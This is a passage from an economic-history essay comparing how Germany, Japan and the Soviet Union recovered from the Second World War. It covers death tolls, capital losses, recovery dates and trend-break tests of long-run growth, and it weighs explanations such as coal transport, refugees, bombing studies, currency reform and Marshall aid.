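Japan lost a smaller share of its people than Germany but more of its wealth. Harrison estimated that deaths between 1941 and 1945 exceeded the number expected in peacetime by 6% of the 1940 population. The war destroyed a quarter of national wealth and 34% of industrial plant and equipment. The 34% is a share of what was left in 1945 plus what the war had destroyed, while Germany's 17% is a share of what existed in 1936, so the two figures are not directly comparable. As in Germany, wartime building made up for the damage to industry, and Harrison found that Japan's stock of industrial assets was no smaller after the war than before it.

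Japan's output fell much further than one would expect from its stock of machines. Okazaki puts output per head in 1945 at $1,346, which was 47% of the 1940 figure and 11% of the American one. The war had wiped out almost all the growth since the end of the nineteenth century. Output per head then grew by an average of 7.1% a year for eleven years, just enough to return it to its 1940 level. In 1956 the Japanese government's annual economic report said that growth through recovery was over.

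Harrison's figures for total output are hard to reconcile with this. They show a fall of only a quarter, from $192 billion in 1940 to $144 billion in 1945. Total output cannot fall by a quarter while output per head falls by more than half unless the population grows by about 60%, which Japan's did not. *Japan's Postwar Economy*, an early account, supports the deeper slump. It put real national income in 1946 at less than 60% of the pre-war figure, and output from factories and mines at 30%. Okazaki's estimate of how far the economy had sunk by the end of the war therefore seems closer to the truth, though the fall may have come a little later than 1945. On Harrison's figure, the economy would have needed growth of only about 3% a year to recover by 1956. The growth rate is therefore less certain than the recovery date, as with Germany.

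But this date also has a problem, because it uses 1940 as the base year. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and by 1940 about 22% of its national income went to the military. The usual base year for Germany and the Soviet Union is 1938. Japan was also at war in 1938, but its output per head was lower than in 1940 and so easier to regain. On Harrison's figures, Japanese output per head in 1950 was still 20% below its 1938 level. At Okazaki's growth rate, Japan would have closed that gap in a little over three years, in 1953 or 1954.

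*Japan's Postwar Economy* used the average of 1934 to 1936, before the war with China, as its base. Income per head was about 79% of that average in 1950 and 16% above it by the end of 1956. If growth was steady between those dates, income per head returned to its pre-war level in about 1954. So on two of the three available base years, Japan recovered at about the same time as Germany, and the upper end of the usual "three to eleven years" comes from the choice of base year.

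Japan's total national income recovered in about 1950, four years before income per head, because the population had grown. By 1956 total income was 50% above its mid-1930s level and income per head was 16% above, which implies a population about 29% larger. Japan had 71.9 million people in 1938, so the increase was about 20 million.

Part of Japan's population increase came from the some six million soldiers and civilians who returned from the lost empire after the surrender. Even if all of them counted as additions, the other 14 million, or about 70% of the increase, must have come from births exceeding deaths. The true share is higher, because many of the repatriates had lived in Japan before the war and so were not additions. The German expellees, by contrast, were mostly new to the places where they settled. Japan replaced its war dead mainly through births, which Germany had not done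 by 1950.

All these figures are for Japan proper. They exclude its colonies in Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria, which in 1938 had nearly 60 million inhabitants and an output equal to 37% of Japan's own. Excluding the colonies makes sense when measuring how Japanese living standards recovered, but the empire itself never recovered, because Japan regained none of them.

### The Soviet Union

No one counted the Soviet dead, and the authorities held no census between those of 1939 and 1959, so demographers have to estimate the losses from changes in the population. Harrison's lecture slides, *World War II* (2019), set out the standard calculation by Evgeny Andreev and colleagues. About 196.7 million people were living within the country's post-war borders when Germany invaded in June 1941, and 16.4 million more were born by the end of 1945. At that point 170.5 million were alive, so 42.6 million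 had died. Some 16 million would have died in normal times. The remaining 26.6 million are the war's excess deaths, or 13.5% of the pre-war population.

The toll is what remains after several subtractions, so errors in any of the other figures affect it. Infant mortality in wartime is uncertain, and up to 2.7 million people may have emigrated. If that many left and the calculation counts them all as dead, the true toll is nearer 24 million. The total also includes deaths only through the end of 1945, so it excludes the famine of 1946, which killed about 1.5 million people.

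Estimates of the physical damage differ more. Harrison wrote in 2010 that the war destroyed a third of Soviet national wealth, but he gave 25% of physical assets in both the 1998 chapter and the 2019 slides. The lower figure is better to use because he defined it as physical destruction, with no allowance for wartime replacement, and returned to it after publishing the higher one. He mentioned the "third" only in passing and did not define it. It may include assets that wore out and were never replaced, but that is a guess.

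The Soviet economy reached its lowest point during the war, unlike those of Germany and Japan. German armies overran land that had been home to more than a third of the Soviet population, and total output fell by 34% between 1940 and 1942. Output then rose while the fighting continued, and by 1945 it was 18% below its 1940 level and only 4% below its 1938 level. The two comparisons differ partly because the Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states, eastern Poland and other territory in 1939 and 1940, which probably made its economy larger independently of any growth.

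Maddison's data have no figure for Soviet output per head in 1945, the crucial year, so Harrison assumed it was the same as in 1946, when the harvest failed and factories were still switching back to peacetime production. He calculated that output per head grew by 8% a year from 1945 to 1948, or 26% in total, so at its post-war low it can have been no more than about a fifth below its 1938 level. But if output per head was the same in 1945 and 1946, all of that growth came in the last two years, at about 12% a year.

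The assumption may understate Soviet output per head in 1945. The 1998 chapter gives a figure for total Soviet output that year, from a different series. Dividing it by a population of 170.5 million gives about $2,010 per person, 6% below 1938. If that figure is right, the transition to peace then reduced output per head further. The recovery date is 1948 either way.

That date is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the Soviet Union was recovering to a low level. In 1950 its output per head was 32% above the 1938 figure and Germany's was 16% below, but Germany's was still about 50% higher than the Soviet Union's. The Soviet population was also about a tenth smaller in 1948 than in June 1941, so output per head could regain its old level while total output on the same territory was still a tenth short. In Germany and Japan the population had grown, and total output recovered several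 years before output per head.

Soviet population figures also show how changed borders can mislead. The population rose from 167 million in 1938 to 170.5 million at the end of 1945, despite the war's losses, because annexations had added more than 21 million people by 1941. Broadberry and Klein's figures allow a fairer comparison. On post-war borders, the population in 1950 was 180 million, still 8.5% below its June 1941 level. (Vonyó gives a fall of 10 to 20% between 1939 and 1950, which fits the position at the end of 1945 better.) By 1973 it was 250 million. Steady growth between 1950 and 1973 would have taken it past the 1941 figure in about 1956, or a little earlier if growth was faster in the 1950s than afterwards. The population therefore took about ten years of peace to regain its 1941 level, compared with three for output per head.

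The Soviet population never returned to the path it would have followed without the war. Besides the 26.6 million excess deaths, about 16 million children who would otherwise have been born were not. Harrison puts the total deficit at the end of 1945 at 42.7 million. Without the war there would have been about 213 million Soviet citizens, so the actual population was a fifth smaller. It then grew by only about 1.2% a year in the late 1940s and 1.4% from 1950 to 1973, compared with an implied 1.8% a year on the no-war path between 1941 and 1945. Even if growth on the no-war path had slowed to the actual rate after 1945, the Soviet population in 1973 would still have been a fifth below that path, a shortfall of about 60 million people.

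### Recovery after the two world wars

European countries recovered faster after the Second World War than after the First. According to Harrison, the losing countries took an average of 9.7 years from the last year of the First World War to regain their pre-war output per head, and 4.4 years from the last year of the Second. The average fell from 3.4 years to 1.5 for the winners and from 3.4 to 1.3 for neutral countries.

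Harrison counts sixteen losers and two winners in the Second World War. The winners must be Britain, whose output per head never fell below its pre-war level, and the Soviet Union, which took three years to recover, because those figures give exactly the winners' average of 1.5 years. The "losers" therefore include countries that Germany had defeated and occupied, such as Norway and Denmark, both of which recovered within a year. Ten of the sixteen appear in his 2010 comparison. They took 4.3 years on average, and only Greece took longer than Germany.

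This slightly exaggerates the gap between the wars, but it does not account for all of it. Germany, Austria, Italy and Finland, the countries in that comparison that fought on the German side, took five years on average to recover, still about half the figure for the losers of the First World War.

Russia is the closest thing to a repeated trial, since two very destructive wars struck much the same country within 30 years. The First World War and the civil war that followed killed about one in ten people between 1914 and 1921. Harrison found that average incomes then took seven to ten years of peace to regain their 1913 level, compared with three years to recover after 1945. Broadberry and Klein estimate that Soviet output per head in 1929 was still 8% below its 1913 level, although total output was slightly higher, which suggests that the first recovery took close to ten years or longer.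 The second war killed a larger share of the population, yet recovery was more than twice as fast, so the death toll alone is a poor guide to how long a recovery will take.

Some countries did much worse after the first war than these averages suggest. Austria had regained its 1913 output per head by 1929, but in 1937, after the Great Depression, its output per head was 11% below the 1913 level. Romania was still 31% below its 1913 level in 1950. Broadberry and Klein warn that data for eastern Europe are less reliable, and Romania's borders changed a great deal, but these problems are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Someone studying recovery from industrial war in 1937, with only the first war as evidence, would have had much less reason for optimism than someone looking back from 1956.

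The table compares the three countries after the Second World War, using 1938 as the base year where the data allow it.

| | Germany | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| War deaths, share of pre-war population | about 9% | about 6% | about 13.5% |
| Physical destruction | 17% of industrial assets (British and American zones) | 25% of national wealth; 34% of industrial assets | 25% of national wealth |
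| Total output in 1945, compared with 1938 | 12% lower | 15% lower, probably more | 4% lower, on larger territory |
| Lowest output per head after the fighting | probably in 1946; depth uncertain | 47% of the 1940 level, in 1945 | at most about a fifth below 1938, in 1946 |
| Output per head back to its pre-war level | 1954 | 1953 or 1954 (1938 level); 1956 (1940 level) | 1948 |
| Annual growth of output per head on the way | 2% from 1945; 4 to 5% from 1950 | 7.1% from 1945 | 8% from 1945; about 12% from 1946 |
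| Output per head in 1950, compared with 1938 | 16% lower | 20% lower | 32% higher |
| Population back to its pre-war number | by 1950, through expellees | by 1950, mainly through births | about 1956 |

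## Checking whether the wars changed long-run growth

Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had all regained their pre-war output per head by 1956, but that doesn't show whether they also returned to trend. People who think the damage healed completely can cite a lecture on the costs of the war, in which Harrison plotted the output of sixteen rich countries and remarked that by the 1960s "you'd never know the war happened."

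### Why the wars vanish from the chart

The sixteen countries are Australia, Austria, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Japan is missing, and so are most of the countries that suffered worst. By Harrison's figures, Poland, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Germany and Greece lost the largest shares of their populations, and of these only Germany is on the chart. The chart also includes Sweden and Switzerland, which stayed neutral.

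Adding countries' output together also lets gains in one country cancel losses in another. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States had produced 40% of the group's output before the war. If American output then rose by half while everyone else's fell by a third, the total would not change. Growth did diverge between countries in the 1940s. Harrison (1998), in *Trends in Soviet Labour Productivity, 1928–1985*, cites tests by the economists Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills in which growth sped up from 1940 in the United States, Canada, Australia and Switzerland. Growth in Austria, Finland, France, Germany and Japan was markedly lower in the 1940s than between the wars.

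Economists usually draw long-run growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances stand for equal percentage changes and steady growth is a straight line. This scale is right for comparing growth rates, but it makes losses look small. Output that grows by 3% a year for 130 years multiplies about 47 times. If a logarithmic chart of that growth were ten centimetres tall, a permanent loss of a fifth of output would lower the line by about six millimetres.

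So the chart is decent evidence about the rich world's total and poor evidence about any one country in it.

### Jánossy's trendline

In *The End of the Economic Miracle*, Jánossy (1971) argued that the post-war booms in Japan, West Germany and elsewhere were returns to each country's old trendline, meaning its pre-war growth extended forward. He argued that a boom would last until production reached the level it would have reached without the war.

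Harrison explains that Jánossy thought governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain had misread the boom. Some officials declared recovery complete once output had regained its old level or workers had repaired the factories. They overlooked how far output still had to catch up, so they expected too little growth over the next decade. Others assumed the boom would last, made plans that were too ambitious, and then treated the slowdown as a failure.

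The rival view is that the wars moved countries onto a new growth path, which might be parallel to the old one but lower, or might be steeper or flatter. Economists call a lasting change in the level or slope of a growth path a trend break.

Both views are compatible with fast growth after 1945, so we have to look at what happened after the boom to choose between them. If Jánossy was right, growth should fall back to roughly its pre-war rate once output reaches the line. A country whose output settles below the line, or crosses it and keeps pulling away, is evidence against his view.

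### How economists test for a break

Take the gap between a country's actual output and its trendline. A simple model of how that gap behaves is:

gap this year = a × gap last year + this year's new shock

If a is 0.9, the shock is temporary. A 10% shortfall shrinks to 9% after one year and 8.1% after two, and half of it is gone in under seven years. If a is exactly 1, the shortfall stays at 10% until another shock changes it. Output then has no tendency to return to any trend line, and economists say it has a "unit root" or follows a random walk. The standard test assumes that a equals 1 and checks whether the data make this implausible.

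In 1989 the econometrician Pierre Perron pointed out a flaw in this procedure. Suppose a country's trendline dropped once, in 1944, and then carried on as before. If an economist fits a single straight line to the whole century, output will be above or below that line for decades at a time, which looks like the effect of shocks that never fade. Later researchers therefore let the line break, trying every possible year and keeping the one that gives the strongest evidence against a random walk.

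When economists reject a random walk in favour of a broken trend, they have found that the effects of ordinary shocks, such as recessions, wore off. But at the break, the country moved to a different trend line and stayed there for as long as the data run, so this finding is close to the opposite of "barely bent".

### Results for the rich countries

Dan Ben-David and David Papell ran such a test in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and Steady State Growth* (1995). They used Maddison's annual figures for sixteen countries, mostly running from the 1860s or 1870s to 1989, and allowed each country one break. They tested total output and output per head separately, for 32 series in all, and rejected a random walk in 16. For Japan and most of continental Europe, the break came with the Second World War. For Britain, Finland and Sweden it came with the First World War, and for the United States,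 Canada and Australia with the start of the Great Depression. Growth was generally faster after the break than before.

The test allowed only one break per country, so it could not pick up both the wartime shock and the end of the post-war boom. Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001), in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, reran it on the same data, allowing two breaks. They rejected a random walk in 24 of the 32 series. The table gives their estimates of annual growth in output per head for five countries and for the average of all sixteen.

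| | Break years | Before the first break | Between the breaks | After the second break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1929, 1955 | 1.77% | 2.13% | 1.85% |
| Britain | 1918, 1945 | 1.12% | 1.13% | 2.13% |
| France | 1939, 1974 | 1.29% | 3.49% | 1.86% |
| Germany | 1944, 1958 | 1.83% | 6.81% | 2.76% |
| Japan | 1944, 1973 | 1.69% | 7.68% | 3.29% |
| Average of sixteen | | 1.32% | 3.39% | 2.39% |

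Jánossy was partly right. Nine of the sixteen countries slowed down after a post-war spurt, as he expected, and countries whose output had fallen more sharply tended to grow faster afterwards. Five of the nine had slowed in the 1950s or 1960s, which fits the end of a recovery better than the 1973 jump in oil prices that many people blame for the slowdown.

Jánossy was wrong about how far growth would fall. Of the nine countries, only the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands went back to about their old growth rates, while the other six kept growing faster than before. France returned to its old path after the First World War, as Jánossy's thesis predicts. After the Second, it was already above its old path by the 1950s and kept growing fast until 1974, when it was far above it.

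Crafts and Mills reached a similar result in *Europe's Golden Age*, which studied output per head in seventeen countries from the late nineteenth century to 1989. They used Maddison's figures, plus a newer series for Spain, and allowed for several breaks in the trend. They rejected a random walk in every country. In every western European country but one, recent incomes were higher than they would have been if growth had continued at its pre-1914 trend. They attributed the exceptional growth of 1951 to 1973 partly to reconstruction and partly to catching up. Their later paper, *After the Golden Age* (Mills and Crafts 2000), found that trend growth had fallen since the early post-war years but was still generally higher than before the Second World War.

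Vonyó gave reconstruction a larger role. In *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth*, he tested Jánossy's thesis against competing explanations and found that reconstruction explained most of how fast the core western economies grew during the 1950s and 1960s and how much their growth rates differed. Both findings can be true, because war damage could explain why West Germany grew so much faster than Britain in the 1950s while something else raised both countries' long-run growth rates.

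So long-run growth did rise in most rich countries. These tests can date the change but not identify its cause, so they don't show that the wars did no lasting harm, or that they did some good. If new technology and freer trade would have raised growth anyway, a country could be well above its old trend line and still below where it would have been without the wars.

### A challenge to the tests

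Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, argued that the older tests were biased and could find a broken trend where none existed. Researchers had assumed one or two breaks without first checking for any, allowed for breaks only if output followed a trend and not if it followed a random walk, and chosen the break dates that counted most heavily against a random walk.

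Kejriwal and Lopez's own method first checks whether the growth rate changed, with a test that works whether or not output follows a random walk. They applied it to nineteen countries from 1870 to 2006. In thirteen, including Germany, Japan and Britain, the growth rate had clearly changed and was higher in the last period than in the first. Australia and Canada showed no break. These results agree with the earlier work, but when Kejriwal and Lopez then tested for a random walk, they could not reject it for any of the countries.

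If they are right, output had no fixed trend to recover to. Every shock would move output permanently, and a country that made up its losses would have done so through later good luck or faster growth. They treat their result as strong evidence for this view, which seems to overstate it. A test can fail to reject a random walk even when output doesn't follow one, and with 137 annual figures per country it is hard to tell a gap that closes over thirty years from one that never closes. Harrison makes the related point that the difference may hardly matter to the people living through such a gap.

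### The United States, Germany and Japan

The claim that the wars barely changed long-run growth fits the United States best. Its output per head grew 1.85% a year after 1955, compared with 1.77% before 1929, and by the end of the 1980s its output was slightly above its original path. Kejriwal and Lopez found a one-off shift in the level of US output around the Second World War but no change in its growth rate. Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, found a single unbroken trend for the United States and Canada, but lasting changes in growth for seven other rich countries and four Asian ones. The American record matters because the United States was the leading economy, and a lasting setback there might have slowed the spread of new technology everywhere. But it is weak evidence about recovery, since the wars destroyed very little on American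 soil.

For Germany, the answer depends on the test. When Ben-David and colleagues let the trend's level change but not its slope, they found breaks in output per head in 1944 and 1946, and rejected a random walk. This looks like a crash followed by a rebound, with the same underlying growth before and after. When they let the slope change as well, growth rose from 1.83% a year before the war to 2.76% after 1958, but they could no longer reject a random walk at the usual significance level. Kejriwal and Lopez did find changes in Germany's growth rate. It is reasonable to conclude from these results that the war did not lower Germany's long-run growth, but not that Germany returned to its old path.

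Japan is a clearer case, because its long-run growth rate rose a great deal. Its post-war spurt ended in 1973, two years after Jánossy's book appeared in English with a chapter called "The End of the Japanese Economic Miracle". But growth then settled at 3.29% a year, nearly twice the pre-war rate of 1.69%. That cut the time output per head takes to double from about 41 years to about 21. The data stop in 1989, just before a long period of slow growth in Japan, so the later figure overstates its long-run growth.

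### Three trend lines for the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union is the best warning about how much depends on the choice of years. Harrison measured growth in output per worker over three periods and got three very different trends. From 1946 to 1961, output per worker grew by 3.8% a year, which adds up to a rise of about 75%. How much of that was recovery depends on which trend one takes as normal:

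| Years used | Trend growth per year | Rise that the trend alone would give, 1946–1961 | Extra rise left for catch-up to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1961 | 3.8% | 75% | none |
| 1928–1973 | 2.0% | 35% | 30% |
| 1913–1973 | 1.3% | 21% | 44% |

An economist who looked only at the first period would think the Soviet economy was healthy and growing at its normal rate. Some Western economists did more or less this, and began to calculate when the Soviet Union would overtake the United States. The second trend implies that a little under half of the growth from 1946 to 1961 was recovery from the Second World War, the purges of 1937 and the forced collectivization of farms that began in 1929. The third implies that the Soviet Union was also still recovering from the First World War and the civil war, and that its normal growth was too slow ever to catch up with the West.

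The longest period also has weaknesses. It relies on a single figure for 1913, with no data between then and 1928, and there is some evidence that an unusually good harvest made 1913 a better year than normal. A high starting point makes later growth look slower, so 1.3% may be too low. The trend also includes the country's disasters, among them a revolution and a civil war, so returning to it is a modest achievement.

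In his 1998 article Harrison tested Jánossy's thesis on annual Soviet figures from 1928 to 1985. He assumed that the same trendline applied before and after the war, and estimated its slope and how fast the economy returned to it. The trend for output per worker was growth of 2.1% a year. Output per worker fell away from that trend from 1937 until the end of the war, and afterwards about 7% of the remaining gap closed each year. Half the gap was left after about nine years, and a little over a tenth after thirty. The Soviet Union regained its old output per head in 1948, but by this measure it was only halfway back to trend in 1954 and still slightly below it in 1973, when the trend slowed to 0.5% a year.

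These estimates also give a rough idea of the cumulative loss of output, which later growth does not replace. They imply output per worker was about a quarter below trend when the war ended. With the gap closing by 7% a year, the shortfalls after 1945 add up to roughly four years of normal output.

Harrison acknowledged that the result depends heavily on the figures for 1928 to 1930, which fix the early part of the trend line. It also depends on the measure of output. Earlier tests that he reviewed found that total Soviet output stayed about 37% below its pre-war trend, with no sign of catching up by the early 1970s, and that output per head suffered a permanent loss of about 11%. Output per worker did better partly because the share of Soviet citizens with jobs rose very quickly before the war, from about a third in 1928 to 45% in 1940. This raised output per head at a rate that no country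 could sustain for long, so output per head could not have stayed on its pre-war trend even without a war. The loss in total output is harder to attribute to the steep pre-war trend, because some of that output would have come from people who had died or were never born.

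## Working out why the recoveries were possible

Fast recoveries from war puzzled people long before 1945. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill argued that they happen because most wealth is new. People constantly use up food, clothes, tools and materials and make more. Mill reckoned that most of England's wealth, by value, was less than twelve months old. An army that devastates a country therefore destroys things that the inhabitants would soon have used up and replaced anyway. If the inhabitants survive with their skills and their land, they can replace what was destroyed by working about as hard as usual, though they have to go without in the meantime.

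Mill thought recovery depended mainly on whether the war had depopulated the country, though the survivors also needed enough food to stay alive and fit for work. Later in the book he added that a shortage of capital raises profits. Higher profits encourage people to save and invest, and keep money in the country that would otherwise have gone abroad or into speculation. He limited this argument to rich countries and to losses not "of inordinate amount", which he didn't define.

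His argument fits an economy of grain, cloth and hand tools better than one of railways and steelworks, which last for decades and take years to rebuild. Putting numbers on the mechanism helps to explain recovery in the second kind of economy.

### Halving the capital, the workers or the know-how

Economists often describe an economy with a production function, a formula that links output to what goes into making it. A standard one is:

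Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, railways) and L is the number of workers. A is efficiency, meaning how much output a given amount of capital and labour produces. It covers technical knowledge and organization, such as whether coal reaches the power station. The exponent of one third means that 1% more capital raises output by about a third of 1%. Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008) used this value in *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* because capital earns about a third of national income.

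Suppose a country has capital of 300 and an output of 100 a year. Each year 5% of the capital wears out, and people invest 15% of output, which is just enough to replace it. Then a war destroys half the capital but kills nobody. Output falls by only about a fifth, to 79, because everyone is still at work and shares the machines that are left. An extra machine now adds more output, so the yearly return on new investment, before subtracting wear, rises from 11% to almost 18%. People invest 12 a year while only 7.5 wears out, so capital grows and output climbs back towards 100.

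The climb is slow, however. Output grows by about 1% in the first year, and half the gap remains after 20 years. People can speed it up by consuming less. If they invest 30% of output instead of 15%, output is back at 100 in about nine and a half years, but their consumption at the start drops from 85 to 56, which is the "going without" that Mill described. Even then, growth begins at only 3.5% a year, about half the rate Japan averaged over eleven years.

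The same formula shows what happens if the war halves something else.

| What the war halves | Output at once | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 79 | 100 |
| Workers | 63 | 50 |
| Efficiency | 50 | 35 |

Ordinary saving can reverse only the loss of capital. If half the workers are lost, the rest have more machines than they can use or afford to replace, so capital shrinks until output has halved too. Output per worker returns to its original level, but total output stays lower until births or immigration replace the lost workers. A lasting loss of efficiency is worse, because it makes people poorer and they then can't afford to maintain the capital they have.

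But if people can restore efficiency quickly, output doubles just as quickly, without much building. This is the best clue to what happened in Germany.

### Idle factories in Germany

The war destroyed only about 17% of West Germany's industrial capital, and wartime building had more than replaced that. Vonyó's *The Audit of Defeat* (2018) puts the share of machinery seriously damaged at only 6.5%. By the formula above, even losing 17% of capital without replacing it would lower output by only about 6%. Yet at the start of 1946, German industrial production was barely one fifth of its pre-war level.

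Eichengreen and Ritschl estimate that West German industrial capacity in 1948 was 13% above its 1936 level. People at the time did not know this. Early post-war estimates suggested that industrial capital had fallen by more than a third, and in 1947 the American military government forecast that just repairing the damaged homes in its area would take about thirty years.

The factories were hard to destroy because they were numerous, scattered and difficult to identify from the air. The Allies did more damage to the German war effort by bombing railways, canals and fuel plants. Firms also had machinery to spare, since most of the metal industries worked a single shift. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, call the modern industrial economy a "tough target" for bombing and blockade. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the demolition of all fixed industrial assets before the Allies arrived,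 which could have done more damage than the bombers. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, sabotaged the order with the help of factory owners, sometimes by arming the workers.

German industry stopped because the railways could not move enough coal. Between August 1944 and February 1945, output from the Ruhr mines fell by more than half, yet coal stockpiles there grew fivefold. Transport failed again in the frozen winter of 1946–47. Miners dug 24% more coal in March than in October, but stocks in the mining district rose from 318,000 tons to 1.2 million while factories elsewhere shut down for lack of fuel. The Allied military governments then gave the railways priority. By November 1947 the number of working locomotives was back to normal, and by February 1948 the mines had cleared almost all their stocks.

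Eichengreen and Ritschl measured how much this kind of disruption mattered. Between 1944 and 1946, West German output per head fell by 47% a year, or about 72% in all. Capital per worker fell by 31%, which on its own would have lowered output by only about 12%. Almost all the rest of the decline came from efficiency, which fell by 69% and then rose by 15 to 20% a year until 1950. The comparison exaggerates the loss somewhat, because forced labour and very long hours had inflated output in 1944. But in 1950 efficiency was still 30 to 40% below its 1941 level, which left plenty of room for fast growth in the following decade.

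Capital explains surprisingly little of that growth either. West German output grew by nearly 8% a year in the 1950s and capital by 6%. With capital weighted at a third, its growth contributed about 2 percentage points a year, or about a quarter of the total. Eichengreen and Ritschl also tested whether growth came from workers leaving unproductive farms for factories. Even on assumptions chosen to favour that explanation, the shift added less than three quarters of a percentage point a year.

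### Refugees in the wrong places

West Germany also had more workers than before the war. Its population rose from 39 million in 1939 to nearly 48 million in 1950, and its labour force by more than 12%. It had taken in 7.9 million expellees from further east and 1.6 million refugees from East Germany. These newcomers were more likely than other West Germans to be of working age. They were also more willing or more obliged to change jobs, and 48% did so between 1939 and 1950, compared with 34% of other West Germans.

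At first many of the newcomers lived far from the work. Bombing had destroyed housing in the big cities, so the authorities sent them to villages and small towns. Schleswig-Holstein, a farming state in the north, grew from 1.6 million people to 2.6 million. Unemployment there and in other rural areas was very high, while factories in the cities were short of workers. In *The bombing of Germany*, Vonyó (2012) found that this shortage left industrial capacity idle until builders had replaced the urban housing.

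Jánossy's trendline thesis holds that a country's long-run output depends on the skills of its workforce, and that a lack of capital holds production back only temporarily. Vonyó tested this on West German industry and found that in 1950 its large-scale branches lacked labour, not capital. They had more capital per worker than in 1939. So Mill and Jánossy were right that recovery depended on people and skills, but in Germany bringing workers, coal and machines back together was a bigger job than rebuilding the machines.

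### Bombed cities in Japan

The best statistical evidence on bombing comes from Japan. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein studied 303 Japanese cities. American bombers had destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 cities they targeted, but about 80% of the cities in the study had escaped almost untouched, which let Davis and Weinstein compare the two groups.

Davis and Weinstein asked whether cities that shrank more between 1940 and 1947 grew faster between 1947 and 1960. The coefficient linking the two growth rates should be 0 if the damage was permanent and −1 if each percentage point of growth lost in the war was regained afterwards. Cities shrink for many reasons, so they used only the part of the wartime change that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings. They estimated a coefficient of −1.048, with a standard error of 0.097. The typical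 bombed city had regained its old relative size within 15 years. When they allowed for how fast each city had been growing before the war, the recovery was about three quarters complete in 1960 and complete by 1965.

Government spending contributed little to the recoveries. In the four cities with the heaviest destruction (Tokyo, Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Osaka), reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of growth that ranged from 55 to 96%.

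One objection is that most of these people were just going home. In the cities that suffered casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population, and most of the population loss came from people leaving because they had nowhere to live. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder to explain this way, since the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% and 8.5% of their inhabitants. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth paths, though Hiroshima took longer than most. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, a follow-up covering 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein (2008) reported that a typical city even recovered the same industries it had before.

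These results concern the cities' *relative* size. Japan's cities could have returned to their old ranking even if the whole country had sunk into permanent poverty. The bombed cities could also draw people and materials from a large, mostly undamaged country. The results show that destroying a place does little lasting harm when the economy around it recovers, but they don't explain why that economy recovered.

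Research on recovery within Hiroshima suggests that expectations also mattered. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* finds that the destroyed centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years, and that the site's natural or transport advantages don't explain this. In the model Yamagishi (2023) presented, central Hiroshima recovered because people and firms gain from being near each other and because they expected the centre to recover. A shopkeeper who thinks nobody else is coming back has little reason to reopen. Davis and Weinstein found no sign that bombed cities settled into a different state, perhaps because everyone knew where the centre had been and expected others to return there.

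### The 1948 currency reform

In June 1948 the western occupiers replaced Germany's Reichsmark with the Deutschmark, and Ludwig Erhard, who ran the economic administration in the British and American zones, lifted many price controls. In the popular story, the German economic miracle began then.

The currency reform certainly removed an obstacle, because money had become nearly useless under the old controls. Farmers sold their eggs and meat on the black market instead of delivering them at official prices. City rations sometimes fell to 1,000 calories a day, and to 800 in the Ruhr. *The Audit of Defeat* describes factory workers who worked four or five days of a six-day week and spent the rest of their time looking for food. In the growth model, all of this lowers A, and a currency people will accept raises it again. Markets did revive after the reform, as Vonyó noted in VoxEU.

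It is harder to show that the reform was the turning point. The railways had recovered the previous winter, and Marshall aid, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, began the following month. The reform was also less radical than its reputation suggests. According to Eichengreen and Ritschl, Erhard was carrying out a programme that officials and business leaders had been developing since the early 1940s. The government kept fixing the prices of coal, electricity, rail transport and rented housing, and large parts of the economy stayed under 1930s rules. Vonyó's research found that macroeconomic policy in general mattered surprisingly little and that the state contributed most through urban rebuilding, according to Bocconi University, where he works.

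The reform and the London Agreement of 1953 also wrote down Germany's debts. West German public debt stayed below 25% of national income until the 1970s, while Britain, one of the victors, began the post-war period at 175%.

### How much outside help mattered

Between 1948 and 1951 the United States gave or lent Western European countries $12.7 billion in Marshall aid. Britain received 26% of it, France 18% and West Germany 11%. Harrison puts the total at 2.5% of the recipients' national product and about a fifth of their investment.

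A country that invested an extra 2.5% of its output every year, at the 18% return in the earlier example, would gain less than half a percentage point of growth a year. That is useful, but far too little to explain the recoveries. The aid may have done more where dollars bought a scarce material that a whole factory couldn't run without.

Several historians think the conditions attached to Marshall aid mattered more than the amount. Governments had to open up trade and lift wartime controls. France and other victims of Germany got aid in place of the reparations they were demanding, which made it easier for them to accept a German revival. Some economists, including Eichengreen, had also argued that the aid helped persuade unions to accept lower wages in return for higher investment. Eichengreen and Ritschl later found little sign of this in West Germany before the mid-1950s. In 1950, for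 example, the miners' union there won pay rises of 9% and 10%.

Earlier, less famous food aid may have been more important for Germany. In the first three years of occupation, Britain and the United States spent $1.5 billion on food for Germans, nearly as much as the western zones later received in Marshall aid. Germany had lost its eastern farmland and could not feed its cities. Without foreign food aid, it might not have met Mill's requirement that survivors "are not starved afterwards".

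### From holding Germany down to building it up

At first, the same occupiers meant to keep Germany poor. The Morgenthau Plan, named after the American treasury secretary, would have turned it into a mainly farming country. In March 1946 the Allies capped industrial production at 50 to 55% of its 1938 level, banned products such as ball bearings and synthetic rubber, and listed about 1,800 West German plants for dismantling.

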